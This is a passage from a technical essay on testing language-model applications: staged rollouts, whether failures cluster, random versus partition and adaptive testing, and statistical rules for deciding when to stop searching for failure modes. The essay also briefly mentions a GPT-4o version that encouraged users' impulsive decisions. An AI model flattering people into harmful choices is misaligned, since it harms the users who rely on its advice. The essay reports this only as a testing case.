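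| Brevity instruction in Claude Code | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

(The range for misrouting covers the first fix and its completion on Anthropic's own platforms. One partner's platform took longer.)

The harm from a defect depends on how many days it is live, the share of traffic exposed to it and the damage each failure does. At full release, the gift-card defect affects about 62 customers a day, so it would affect about 2,100 in 34 days.

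A small rollout reduces the number of customers a defect affects after the first complaint, though not the number affected before it. If 5% of affected customers complain, the first complaint comes after 20 failures on average, which takes about eight hours at full release and about a month at 1% of traffic. If the team then needs a week to find the cause and withdraw the version, the defect will affect another 437 customers at full release, but only four or five at 1%.

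That week is a realistic allowance. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the deleted reasoning, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the bug from its staff. The three changes to Claude Code also affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Google advises running only one canary release at a time, which makes it easier to tell which change caused a problem. A team can also withdraw a suspicious version before looking for the cause.

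Late discovery can cause further problems. The bug that deleted reasoning probably also made users reach their usage limits faster, and Anthropic reset the limits for all subscribers. But early discovery can also lead a developer to withhold improvements. GPT-6.1 Astra was reportedly less prone to laziness than earlier models, so when OpenAI cancelled its release, users were spared its faults but lost that improvement.

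Rolling back a release quickly works best when the damage can be repaired. The shop can search its records for the customers who heard about only one payment and write to them. Restoring the old version of GPT-4o couldn't undo an impulsive decision that the newer version had encouraged, and a rollback can't recover leaked bank details. A small trial is also unlikely to give any warning of such a leak. If it happens once in a million conversations, a version with 1% of the shop's traffic would run for more than eight years, on average, before the first leak.

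## Whether failures cluster, and how that should shape testing

If a team can grade only 500 conversations before a release, the best way to choose them depends on whether the application's failures cluster. If failures are scattered, so that finding one doesn't help predict the next, it is hard to do better than random sampling. If they cluster on certain kinds of input, tests aimed at those inputs can find them in far fewer runs. Much of the disagreement between people who favour replaying traffic and people who favour slices or adaptive search comes from different expectations about whether failures cluster.

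### Random tests against grouped tests

Software engineers have argued about random testing since the 1970s. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the disagreement to two textbooks. A 1979 book described random testing as probably the poorest method of choosing tests, while a 1978 book recommended it for the final test of a program. The main alternative was partition testing, which divides all possible inputs into groups and takes some tests from each.

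If a program's overall failure rate is p, n random tests reveal at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If a team instead takes nᵢ tests from each group i, which has failure rate pᵢ, the probability is

1 − (1 − p₁)^(n₁) · (1 − p₂)^(n₂) · … · (1 − pₖ)^(nₖ).

In 1984 Duran and Ntafos used simulations to compare random testing with partition testing, which divides the inputs into groups and tests each one. They used 25 or 50 groups, with one test in each. The program had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all of a group's inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of them. Partition testing did only slightly better, though these conditions seem to favour it. About 32 random tests were as good as 25 partition tests, and random testing doesn't require anyone to devise groups.

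Hamlet and Taylor found this result so counterintuitive that they reran the simulation with many other settings in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990). Random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. They then changed the model so that the groups with the highest failure rates were also rare in use, as gift-card refunds are. At one setting, this change raised partition testing's chance of finding a failure from 68% to 71% and lowered random testing's from 58% to 48%.

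They concluded that groups help only when a team uses them to test more heavily where failures are likely. They suggested "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code that has failed before, changed late in the project or makes its developers uneasy. The shop began to accept part-payment by gift card only in June, so a team following this advice would have had a good reason to test that payment option.

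### Groups that match the failing region, and groups that don't

Failures on gift-card refunds occur in 0.19% of the shop's conversations. With 500 random tests, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0019)^500, or 61%. Now suppose the team divides its traffic into 50 groups and tests ten conversations from each. The result depends on which group the gift-card refunds fall into:

| Group that contains the gift-card refunds | Its share of traffic | Tests it would get in a random 500 | Chance of seeing the failure with 10 tests |
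|---|---|---|---|
| Gift-card refunds only | 0.2% | 1 | Over 99.99% |
| All orders paid for partly by gift card | 1% | 5 | 88% |
| All refunds | 5% | 25 | 32% |
| Everything that fits no other group | 90% | 450 | 2% |

If the groups are unrelated to the defect, such as customers sorted by birthday, gift-card refunds are spread evenly over all 50 groups and the chance is still about 61%. Testing ten refunds is worse than random sampling, which would have included about 25 refunds.

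Testing each group of inputs separately is never worse than random testing if each group gets tests in proportion to its share of traffic. Weyuker and Jeng (1991) proved this in *Analyzing partition testing strategies* for groups of equal size that get the same number of tests. Chen and colleagues describe the extension to groups of any size, where proportional sampling is the only allocation guaranteed to do at least as well as random sampling wherever the failures are. With random sampling, the chance that every test passes, so that no failure is found, is the weighted arithmetic mean of the groups' pass rates raised to the power of the number of tests. Proportional sampling replaces the arithmetic mean with the weighted geometric mean, which is never larger.

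The guarantee is of little use if the groups are too broad. Taking 25 of the 500 tests from refunds raises the chance of seeing the gift-card failure only from 61.4% to 62.0%. Narrower groups can help more. If the team made 500 equal groups and one happened to be gift-card refunds, running one test in each group would reveal the failure 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues report an experiment on programs with deliberately inserted errors, in which equal groups with one test each improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average and 27% at most.

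The near-certainty in the table's first row comes from running ten tests in an area where a random sample would run one. This assumes that the failures are concentrated there, and the last row shows the result when that assumption is wrong.

When the team guesses correctly which group of inputs fails, the failure is also easier to recognise. In 500 random conversations, the team would see about one gift-card failure among ten others, whereas in a group of ten gift-card refunds, nine or ten would fail. The usual measure in this debate, the chance of at least one failure, ignores this difference. It also gives a defect that affects one customer a month the same weight as one that affects 1,900. *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) proposed measuring how reliable the program is when it reaches users, which is closer to what they care about.

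Devising groups also takes time, and *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* examines how much such analysis can slow testing before random tests become more efficient. The shop would need about 1,100 random conversations to match the 88% chance in the table. If devising the groups takes longer than running and grading 600 extra conversations, random sampling is the faster way to find this defect.

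### Spreading tests apart

Adaptive random testing is meant to take advantage of clusters without requiring anyone to guess where they are. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) describes several studies of conventional programs in which the inputs that caused failures formed connected regions. In one of these studies, a large majority of faults produced regions with sharp edges. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) points out that the inputs that don't cause failures should then form connected regions too. A test very close to one that passed will therefore probably pass, which makes it a poor use of a limited number of tests.

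Chen, Leung and Mak (2004), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, give the example of a program that takes two numbers between 0 and 10 and checks whether their sum is above 3, when it should check whether the sum is above 4. The failing inputs form a diagonal strip that covers 3.5% of the square of possible inputs. If the pair (2.2, 2.2) passes, there is little point in trying (2.1, 2.1) next. Their method works as follows:

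1. Run one random test.
2. If it passes, draw ten random candidates for the next test.
3. For each candidate, find the distance to the nearest test already run.
4. Run the candidate for which this distance is largest, and return to step 2 until a test fails.

On 12 small numerical programs with inserted errors, the method needed between 1% and 52% fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure. The reduction was over 30% for nine of the programs. For one program, the method needed 799 tests on average, compared with 1,381 for random testing.

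Adaptive random testing requires a lot of computation because it compares every candidate with every earlier test. With ten candidates at each step, n tests require about 5n² distance calculations, or 5 million for 1,000 tests and 50 billion for 100,000. In *Adaptive random testing*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) evaluated the method on 3,727 programs with inserted errors, using nearly ten trillion tests. On a standard program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within a few milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. Even for a small, fixed number of tests, adaptive random testing was only slightly more likely than random testing to find a failure.

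In *Testing insights*, Meyer (2011) responded to the criticism, which covered a version of the method from Meyer's own group. That version usually needed fewer tests but took 1.6 times as long on average to find the first fault. Meyer agreed that total time is what matters, but rejected the evidence from inserted errors. Meyer argued that tools that insert errors mostly produce slips, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, while the interesting faults come from mistakes in a programmer's reasoning. This objection applies equally to Chen and colleagues' favourable results, which also came from inserted errors.

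### Diverse tests for language model applications

The time spent calculating distances matters much less for language models, because each run can take seconds and somebody has to judge the output. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo therefore tried the idea on 46 prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with blanks for the user's input, in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025). They took the templates from two public collections of tasks with checkable answers and ran them on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

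The method repeatedly picks from an existing pool the input least like those already tested. The most successful distance measure used compression. Under this measure, two texts are close if they compress together into little more space than one of them alone. Choosing 500 inputs from a pool of 1,000 this way took 67 seconds.

Each ordering of the inputs received a score from 0 to 100 for how early it revealed the failures, and random orderings scored about 50. The compression method improved on random ordering by 7.24% on average, or only about 3.6 points. Its best result was on a task about following directions, where the score rose from 48.3 to 82.6. But it did worse than random ordering on 17 of the 46 tasks, and on one logic task the score fell from 49.9 to 35.6.

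A likely reason for these differences is that two texts can be a short distance apart and still differ in how likely the model is to fail on them. For example, the shop's assistant might correctly handle a request to refund an order "paid by card" but fail when the order was "paid by card and gift card". The two requests look very similar, so once the first has passed, a method that avoids similar tests will tend to skip the second. In the study, the version that measured distance by meaning instead was not significantly better than random ordering overall.

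Yoon and colleagues also tried measuring distance only from inputs that had passed, so that the method could still choose inputs close to a failure. This improved the compression method's score on 32 of the 46 tasks, though by less than 1% on average. They argue that seeing several similar failures helps developers find a pattern. In one task, for example, two failures together suggested that the model was mistaking companies for buildings because their descriptions mentioned locations.

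### Arithmetic problems with one bad number

Kim and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence that language model failures cluster. They varied the names and numbers in nine school maths problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. Three small models answered every version many times. A version counted as a failure if a majority vote over a set number of answers, from 4 to 24, was wrong.

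In the most striking cases, a single value in one blank accounted for over 80% of a model's failures on a problem:

| Model | Value | Share of versions with this value | Share of failures with this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | One cup of water in a recipe's ratio | 6.7% | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2/7 as the fraction of balls that are blue | 3.2% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 35 as the size of a field | 11.1% | 81% |

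The wrong answers often repeated the same mistake. When the recipe mentioned one cup of water, Qwen tended to convert cups to teaspoons, which the question didn't require. In one example, gpt-oss calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

These values are warning signs more than causes, because according to the published failure rates, no more than about 6% of the versions with the bad value failed. Gemini had difficulty multiplying 35 by 43, and only one version in 540 (0.19%) contains both numbers, which is almost the same as the share of the shop's traffic that is gift-card refunds. With votes of 16 answers, the published figures imply that nearly all of Gemini's failures on this problem involved this pair, and that the vote on it was wrong about half the time. As with refunds on split payments, the failure required two features together.

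Other problems showed less clustering. The researchers measured clustering as the share of failures that would have to move to other values to be spread evenly. For the most uneven blank in each problem, this share ranged from 21% to 98%.

### How the cross-entropy method narrows the search

Kim and colleagues used this clustering to estimate very low failure rates with fewer runs. They did so with the cross-entropy method, which learns from each batch of failures where to sample next:

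1. Start with a sampler that picks every value of every blank equally often.
2. Draw a batch of versions, run the model on them and keep the failures.
3. Weight each failure by the chance of drawing it under equal sampling, divided by the chance under the current sampler. For each blank, calculate what share of the weighted failures has each value.
4. Move the sampler's probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares. If the batch contains no failures, leave them unchanged.
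5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.
6. Mix the result with the original sampler, so that every version still has some chance of appearing.
7. Estimate the failure rate from this mixture by importance sampling.

In the recipe problem, the sampler at first picks one cup of water 6.7% of the time. If that value accounts for 86% of the weighted failures in every round, its probability rises to 14.6% after one round and 58% after ten.

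The largest saving was for Gemini on the problem about fields, where equal sampling would have needed 156 times as many samples for an equally precise estimate. That result used votes of 16 answers. With votes of four, equal sampling would have needed only 1.06 times as many samples on the same problem. Across all the problems, the median factor was about 4.6 with the largest votes and 2 with the smallest.

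The estimates were precise enough to separate models that look equally good on an ordinary test. On a problem about the length of a fish, with votes of 16, all three models were right over 99.9% of the time, but Qwen failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss.

A team should probably expect smaller savings than these. The published figures use whichever batch size worked best for each level of precision, and a team wouldn't know this size in advance. The method also has to find some failures before it can learn anything. In the recipe problem with votes of 16, Qwen failed on about 0.02% of versions, so a first batch of 500 would contain no failures 90% of the time. Because the sampler fills each blank independently, it also wastes runs when failures form several clusters. If a model failed on 35 × 43 and 20 × 17, the sampler would also learn to try 35 × 17 and 20 × 43.

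### How far the arithmetic results carry

In these experiments the researchers chose the blanks, so they already had a list of every way the inputs could differ. Real conversations don't come with such a list. The shop could build one from its order records, with blanks for the task, payment method and language, and the sampler might then learn to favour refunds and split payments. But the sampler couldn't find a cluster that depended on something missing from the list.

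Majority voting also makes failures look more clustered than they are for users, because it removes scattered errors that users would still see in single replies. On the problem about fields, Gemini failed on 0.87% of versions with a majority vote over four answers and 0.095% with a vote over 16. The larger vote removed about nine tenths of the failures, and most of those left were in the cluster. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well on single answers, or when a model is weak enough at a task to fail in many different ways.

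The results also leave out the nine most reliable of the 27 combinations of model and problem, because the model had no failures in about 100,000 versions of the problem. The researchers expect that larger tests would reveal patterns there too, but nobody knows yet whether any failures there cluster.

Evidence from less controlled settings is mixed. ProbeLLM searched for failures on a wide range of questions, and for five of the models, between a third and a half of the failures it found fitted no group. But two thirds of ChatGPT's goblin mentions came from one optional personality that produced 2.5% of its replies. Failures can also cluster by something other than the input, such as the server, as they did when Anthropic misrouted requests.

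### Splitting the budget

An application can have both clustered and scattered failures. The shop's gift-card failures cluster, while its other failures may be scattered or belong to clusters too small to see. The team can therefore divide its tests between randomly sampled inputs and inputs chosen by educated guess.

Suppose the team draws 250 of its 500 conversations at random and takes the other 250 from 25 kinds of request that it suspects, ten of each. If gift-card refunds are among the 25, the team is almost certain to see the failure. If they aren't, the random half still has a 38% chance of including a gift-card refund, compared with 61% for 500 random conversations. Splitting the conversations this way is more likely to find the failure if the team has more than a 38% chance of guessing the right kind of request.

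For rarer regions, guessing is worthwhile even when the guesses are poor. If a region makes up 0.01% of traffic and the assistant fails on 95% of it, 500 random conversations have less than a 5% chance of revealing the failure. Splitting the budget is better if the team has more than about a 2% chance of including that region among its 25 guesses.

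## When a team can stop searching

Suppose the shop's testers find eight new failure modes in their first week and four in their second. The drop could mean that few remain, or that the testers are running out of ideas while the assistant still has many left. The team can't tell which from the weekly counts alone.

Wildlife biologists use falling catches like these to estimate the size of a population. If two equal searches each find the same share of what is left, and they catch n₁ and then n₂, the estimated total is n₁²/(n₁ − n₂). For the shop, that is 64/4 = 16 failure modes, of which four remain. Aggarwal and Singh argue in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* that a catch can also fall just because the search has limited reach. Their example is the Firefox browser, whose code had already been through decades of security review. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 examined the code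 for two weeks and filed 112 bug reports, and Mozilla confirmed 22 as security vulnerabilities.

Language models used as testers may also stop too soon. Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues found in *MultiVulnBench* that models detect a single security flaw in a file almost perfectly, but the share they detect falls sharply as the number of flaws grows.

A run of checks that finds few or no failures can also be luck. In *AdaStop*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied when to stop checking an image classifier's answers. They start with the images on which the classifier is least certain and stop when the recent error rate falls below the cost of checking an image divided by the value of finding an error. If a check costs $1 and finding an error is worth $20, the threshold is 5%. On 10,000 images with 1,196 errors, a rule based on the last 10 images stopped after finding 30% of the errors. A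 rule based on the last 20 found 79%, and waiting for 50 correct answers in a row found 90%.

These rules count every error, even one that repeats an earlier error. A team looking for unknown defects should count only new failure modes. Otherwise, a search that keeps finding the same gift-card refund error will still seem productive.

### Reading until nothing new turns up

People who review traces by hand often use a rule called saturation. Husain and Shankar advise reading until new traces stop revealing failure modes or changing the existing ones, and suggest a pool of roughly 100 varied traces as a guideline. This is a sensible way to find common problems, but it can easily miss the gift-card defect, because most random samples of 100 conversations wouldn't contain it.

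Reading only failures would reveal that defect but could still miss rarer ones. A failure mode that causes 1% of failures affects about 219 customers a month, and a team that reads 100 failures has a 37% chance of missing it. Finding nothing new in 20 failures is even weaker evidence. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, new modes could still account for up to about 14% of failures, or 3,000 a month at the shop.

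The way a team chooses its traces can also create false saturation. Traces that an AI agent picks because they resemble known failures will rarely reveal unknown ones. The team should therefore judge saturation on traces that it chose some other way, preferably at random.

Saturation also depends on how much detail the categories record. *Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) studied a support agent that helps simulated customers with phone problems. Almost every conversation contained messages that the agent had never sent before, yet on new tasks the agent almost never met a new "state". A state recorded the kind of problem, whether it was fixed, what was blocking a fix and which checks remained. Even a phone fault that was absent from the training data didn't produce a new state, because states didn't record the fault.

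That suited Vatsa and Eiers, whose agent could work through its remaining checks anyway, but it would be a serious problem for a tester. If the shop's only category for these failures is "wrong refund", the first gift-card failure will look like another failure of a kind already found.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Unlike saturation, the Good-Turing estimate gives a team a figure for what it has missed, based on the number of failure modes that have appeared exactly once. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, the estimate goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

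Suppose a random sample of about 9,150 conversations contains 200 failures. A reader assigns each failure to one mode, and 12 modes appear only once. If the team picks one of the 200 failures at random, there is a 12/200 = 6% chance that none of the other 199 has the same mode. The next failure the team sees will be compared with 200 failures instead of 199, which barely changes that chance, so about 6% of further failures will have a new mode.

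The algebra leads to the same result. If mode j causes a share pⱼ of all failures, the probability that it appears exactly once among n failures is n·pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)^(n−1). Adding this up over all modes gives the expected number seen once, f₁. Dividing by n gives

E[f₁]/n = Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)^(n−1).

Each term is a mode's share of failures multiplied by the probability that none of n − 1 failures belongs to it. The sum is the expected share of failures that belong to unseen modes after n − 1 failures. After n failures this share is slightly smaller, so f₁/n overestimates it on average, by at most 1/n.

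The assistant fails in 2.19% of conversations. If 6% of those failures are of kinds the team has never seen, they amount to about 1,300 conversations a month.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes that developers use its estimate of this probability to decide when to release, testing until the estimate falls below the risk they will tolerate. The estimate, which the paper describes as an upper bound, is one only on average. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was at or above the true value in just 53% of samples.

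A team should therefore work out a margin of error. The usual approximation for the standard error is √(f₁ − f₁²/n + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of modes seen exactly twice. If the shop has eight such modes, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points, so the unseen share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 11%, or about 200 to 2,400 conversations a month. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any distribution of modes, but with 200 failures its margin is 36 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful.

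The estimate also requires the team to record every occurrence of a failure. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that public bug archives list most defects once, however many people encountered them. If the shop's tracker also merged duplicates, every mode would appear to have occurred once and the estimate would be 100%. Broad categories make the estimate too low because they leave few modes seen only once.

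Machine learning researchers have started to use the method. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) applies it to the outputs of generative models and finds that the estimates closely track the true unseen share in simulations. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends it to conditions that a deployed system has met too few times to handle reliably, as well as those it has never met. The paper notes, however, that few people have connected this kind of estimate to the risks of deploying machine learning systems.

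### Residual risk in fuzzing

Fuzzing tests software by automatically generating enormous numbers of inputs and running the software on them. A fuzzer may run for days without finding a bug, and its user then has to decide whether to continue. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treated this as an ecologist's problem of estimating how many species a survey has missed.

With no bugs to count, Böhme counts the paths that inputs take through the code. A new kind of crash would register as a new path, so the probability that the next input takes a new path is an upper limit on the residual risk, the probability that the next input reveals a new bug. Böhme estimates this limit by dividing the number of paths seen once by the number of inputs. One test of an image-processing library gave these results:

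| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

After 24 hours the search was about one-ninth as productive as before, but someone who looked only at the time since the last discovery would have thought it had become more productive.

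The estimate covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate. A low estimate is not evidence that the application handles other requests correctly, and it does not measure how often customers will encounter a bug.

Adaptive search also makes the remaining risk harder to estimate. Many fuzzers save any input that reaches new code and make variations of it, so the probability of finding a particular bug rises as the search gets closer to it. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators greatly underestimate the risk in this case. An engineer who relied on them might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

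An adaptive search of the shop's assistant would have the same problem. The search has almost no chance of finding the gift-card defect until it tries a split payment, and afterwards it finds the defect constantly. It also tests variants of each failure, so most failure modes are soon found more than once. The Good-Turing estimate would therefore fall towards zero even if the search had explored very little.

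Researchers have not fully solved the problem of estimating the remaining risk after an adaptive search. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) tested several estimators for adaptive fuzzing on eight programs. One was at least 100 times too low on every program, while the paper's own estimator was typically about 30 times too high. A team can avoid the problem by using adaptive search to find failures and a separate random sample to estimate the remaining risk.

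Lee and Böhme's work on ordinary random fuzzing is easier to apply. One input can reach many new pieces of code at once, which greatly inflates the Good-Turing estimate. They correct this by counting each input that reaches code no other input reached, and counting it only once however many such pieces it reaches. The shop can do the same with conversations that fail in several ways.

### Two testers and the failures both miss

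Another method estimates how many failure modes remain by comparing what two testers found. Suppose Ana finds 20 failure modes and Ben finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Ben has found half of Ana's modes. If the two searches are independent, Ben should have found about half of all the modes, so there are about 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain to be found. In general, if the testers find n₁ and n₂ modes and m are on both lists, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m.

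Biologists call this capture-recapture because they count animals by catching, marking and releasing some of them and then catching a second group. Software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect the same design.

The estimate can be far too low when testers share blind spots, even if they have never spoken to each other. Suppose there are 50 failure modes, ten easy to find and 40 hard, and each of two testers has a 90% chance of finding each easy one and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each tester will find 13 modes, with 8.5 on both lists. The formula gives a total of 13 × 13/8.5, or about 20. Since the testers would have found 17.5 between them, the team would think that two or three modes remained when more than 30 did.

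Other errors make the estimate too high. Testers who specialise in different subjects will find few of the same failures, which suggests that many remain undiscovered. False alarms have a similar effect. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that if one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true total divided by the precision of the other list. If half of the second tester's findings are false, the estimated total doubles.

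Running one language model several times is a poor substitute for using different testers. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared repeated security reviews by language models with the results of Snyk's own scanner. On average over its runs, one configuration of Claude Opus 4.6 found 100% of the scanner's SQL injection findings and 0% of its insecure transport findings. Comparing those runs with one another would not reveal that the insecure transport findings were missing.

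Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how much shared gaps matter when two incomplete logs replace two testers. The study tried to count the AI agent actions that every log had missed. Two of the logs lost records in the same outages, and the 95% interval based on only those two contained the true number of actions in 10 of 277 runs. When the estimate also used the final state of the system the agents had worked on, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277. Another 23 runs had been excluded because of technical problems. Theodoro warns that the output does not show when such an estimate has failed.

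Theodoro also cites two uses of capture-recapture that are closer to testing. One compares several kinds of security audit to estimate how complete a language model's audit is. The other compares language-model judges to estimate the number of wrong labels in a dataset, but its intervals were too wide to improve on a simple count.

The shop will get a better estimate by pairing very different testers, such as a customer-service employee and an adaptive search. It should still treat the result as a probable minimum, because some failures will be hard for both to find.

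### How many, how common and how harmful

Capture-recapture estimates how many failure modes remain, while Good-Turing estimates how often they will occur. The shop's 1,300 unseen failures a month could come from ten modes or a thousand. Böhme's work on fuzzing uses a formula by the statistician Anne Chao, which puts the number of unseen modes at about f₁²/(2f₂). With 12 modes seen once (f₁) and eight seen twice (f₂), that is nine unseen modes, averaging about 146 failures a month each. Nine is an estimate of the minimum, because any number of extremely rare modes could exist and barely affect the sample.

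The same counts can forecast what more reading will achieve. Suppose that five modes appeared three times, three appeared four times and two appeared five times. If the team reads half as many failures again, the expected number of new modes is

12(½) − 8(½)² + 5(½)³ − 3(½)⁴ + 2(½)⁵ ≈ 4.5.

After those 100 extra failures, the unseen share should fall from 6% to about 3.4%, or from 1,300 conversations a month to about 750. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that such forecasts can become unstable once the new sample is larger than the original one.

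Exploration therefore reduces surprises, but with diminishing returns. After one day, the fuzzer in Böhme's example had found an estimated 98% of the paths it could reach, and six more days raised this to 99.7%. Finding a failure mode doesn't make it rarer, so customers benefit only when the team repairs it.

None of these figures measures harm. A leak of bank details once a month would be one failure in about 21,860, so it would have almost no effect on the 6%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas leave weighting by severity to future work, but a team can partly account for severity by counting only severe modes. If two of the 12 modes seen once are severe, about 1% of further failures, or 219 a month, will be both new and severe. If the sample contains no severe failures, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of about 330 severe failures a month.

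### Severity and the cost of reversal

Whether to keep searching depends on what the unseen failures would cost. Suppose it costs the shop $1,000 to find and read 100 more failures, and the team can repair whatever it discovers. By the forecast above, this would prevent about 560 failures a month. The value of preventing them depends on how much harm each one does and how many customers would meet them before the shop withdrew the new version:

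| Unseen failures | Harm from each | Exposure before withdrawal | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong delivery dates | $1 | All traffic for a month | $560 |
| Short refunds | $20 | All traffic for a month | $11,200 |
| Short refunds | $20 | 1% of traffic for a week | $26 |

Before a full release, more reading is clearly worthwhile if the unseen failures are likely to be refunds that are too small, but it costs more than it saves if they are likely to be wrong delivery dates. More reading is also poor value before a small release, provided that the shop's monitoring would detect the failures and the shop can pay customers what they are owed.

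The team doesn't know what the unseen failures are, so it should set a separate limit for each level of severity. It might accept 1,000 conversations a month with new kinds of minor failure, but only 20 with new kinds of failure that cost a customer money. These limits refer to affected conversations rather than failure modes, as the Good-Turing estimate does. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) similarly suggests that companies that certify software set different thresholds for different levels of acceptable residual risk.

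Before relying on any of these limits, the team should change how it searches, for example by bringing in a new tester or starting from different conversations. If the new search immediately finds serious failures, the old one had stopped finding them while many may still have remained.

A leak of bank details is too rare for sampling to rule out, and a rollback can't undo it. The team should keep working until it has prevented the assistant from opening other customers' records and several different kinds of search have failed to find a way around that restriction.
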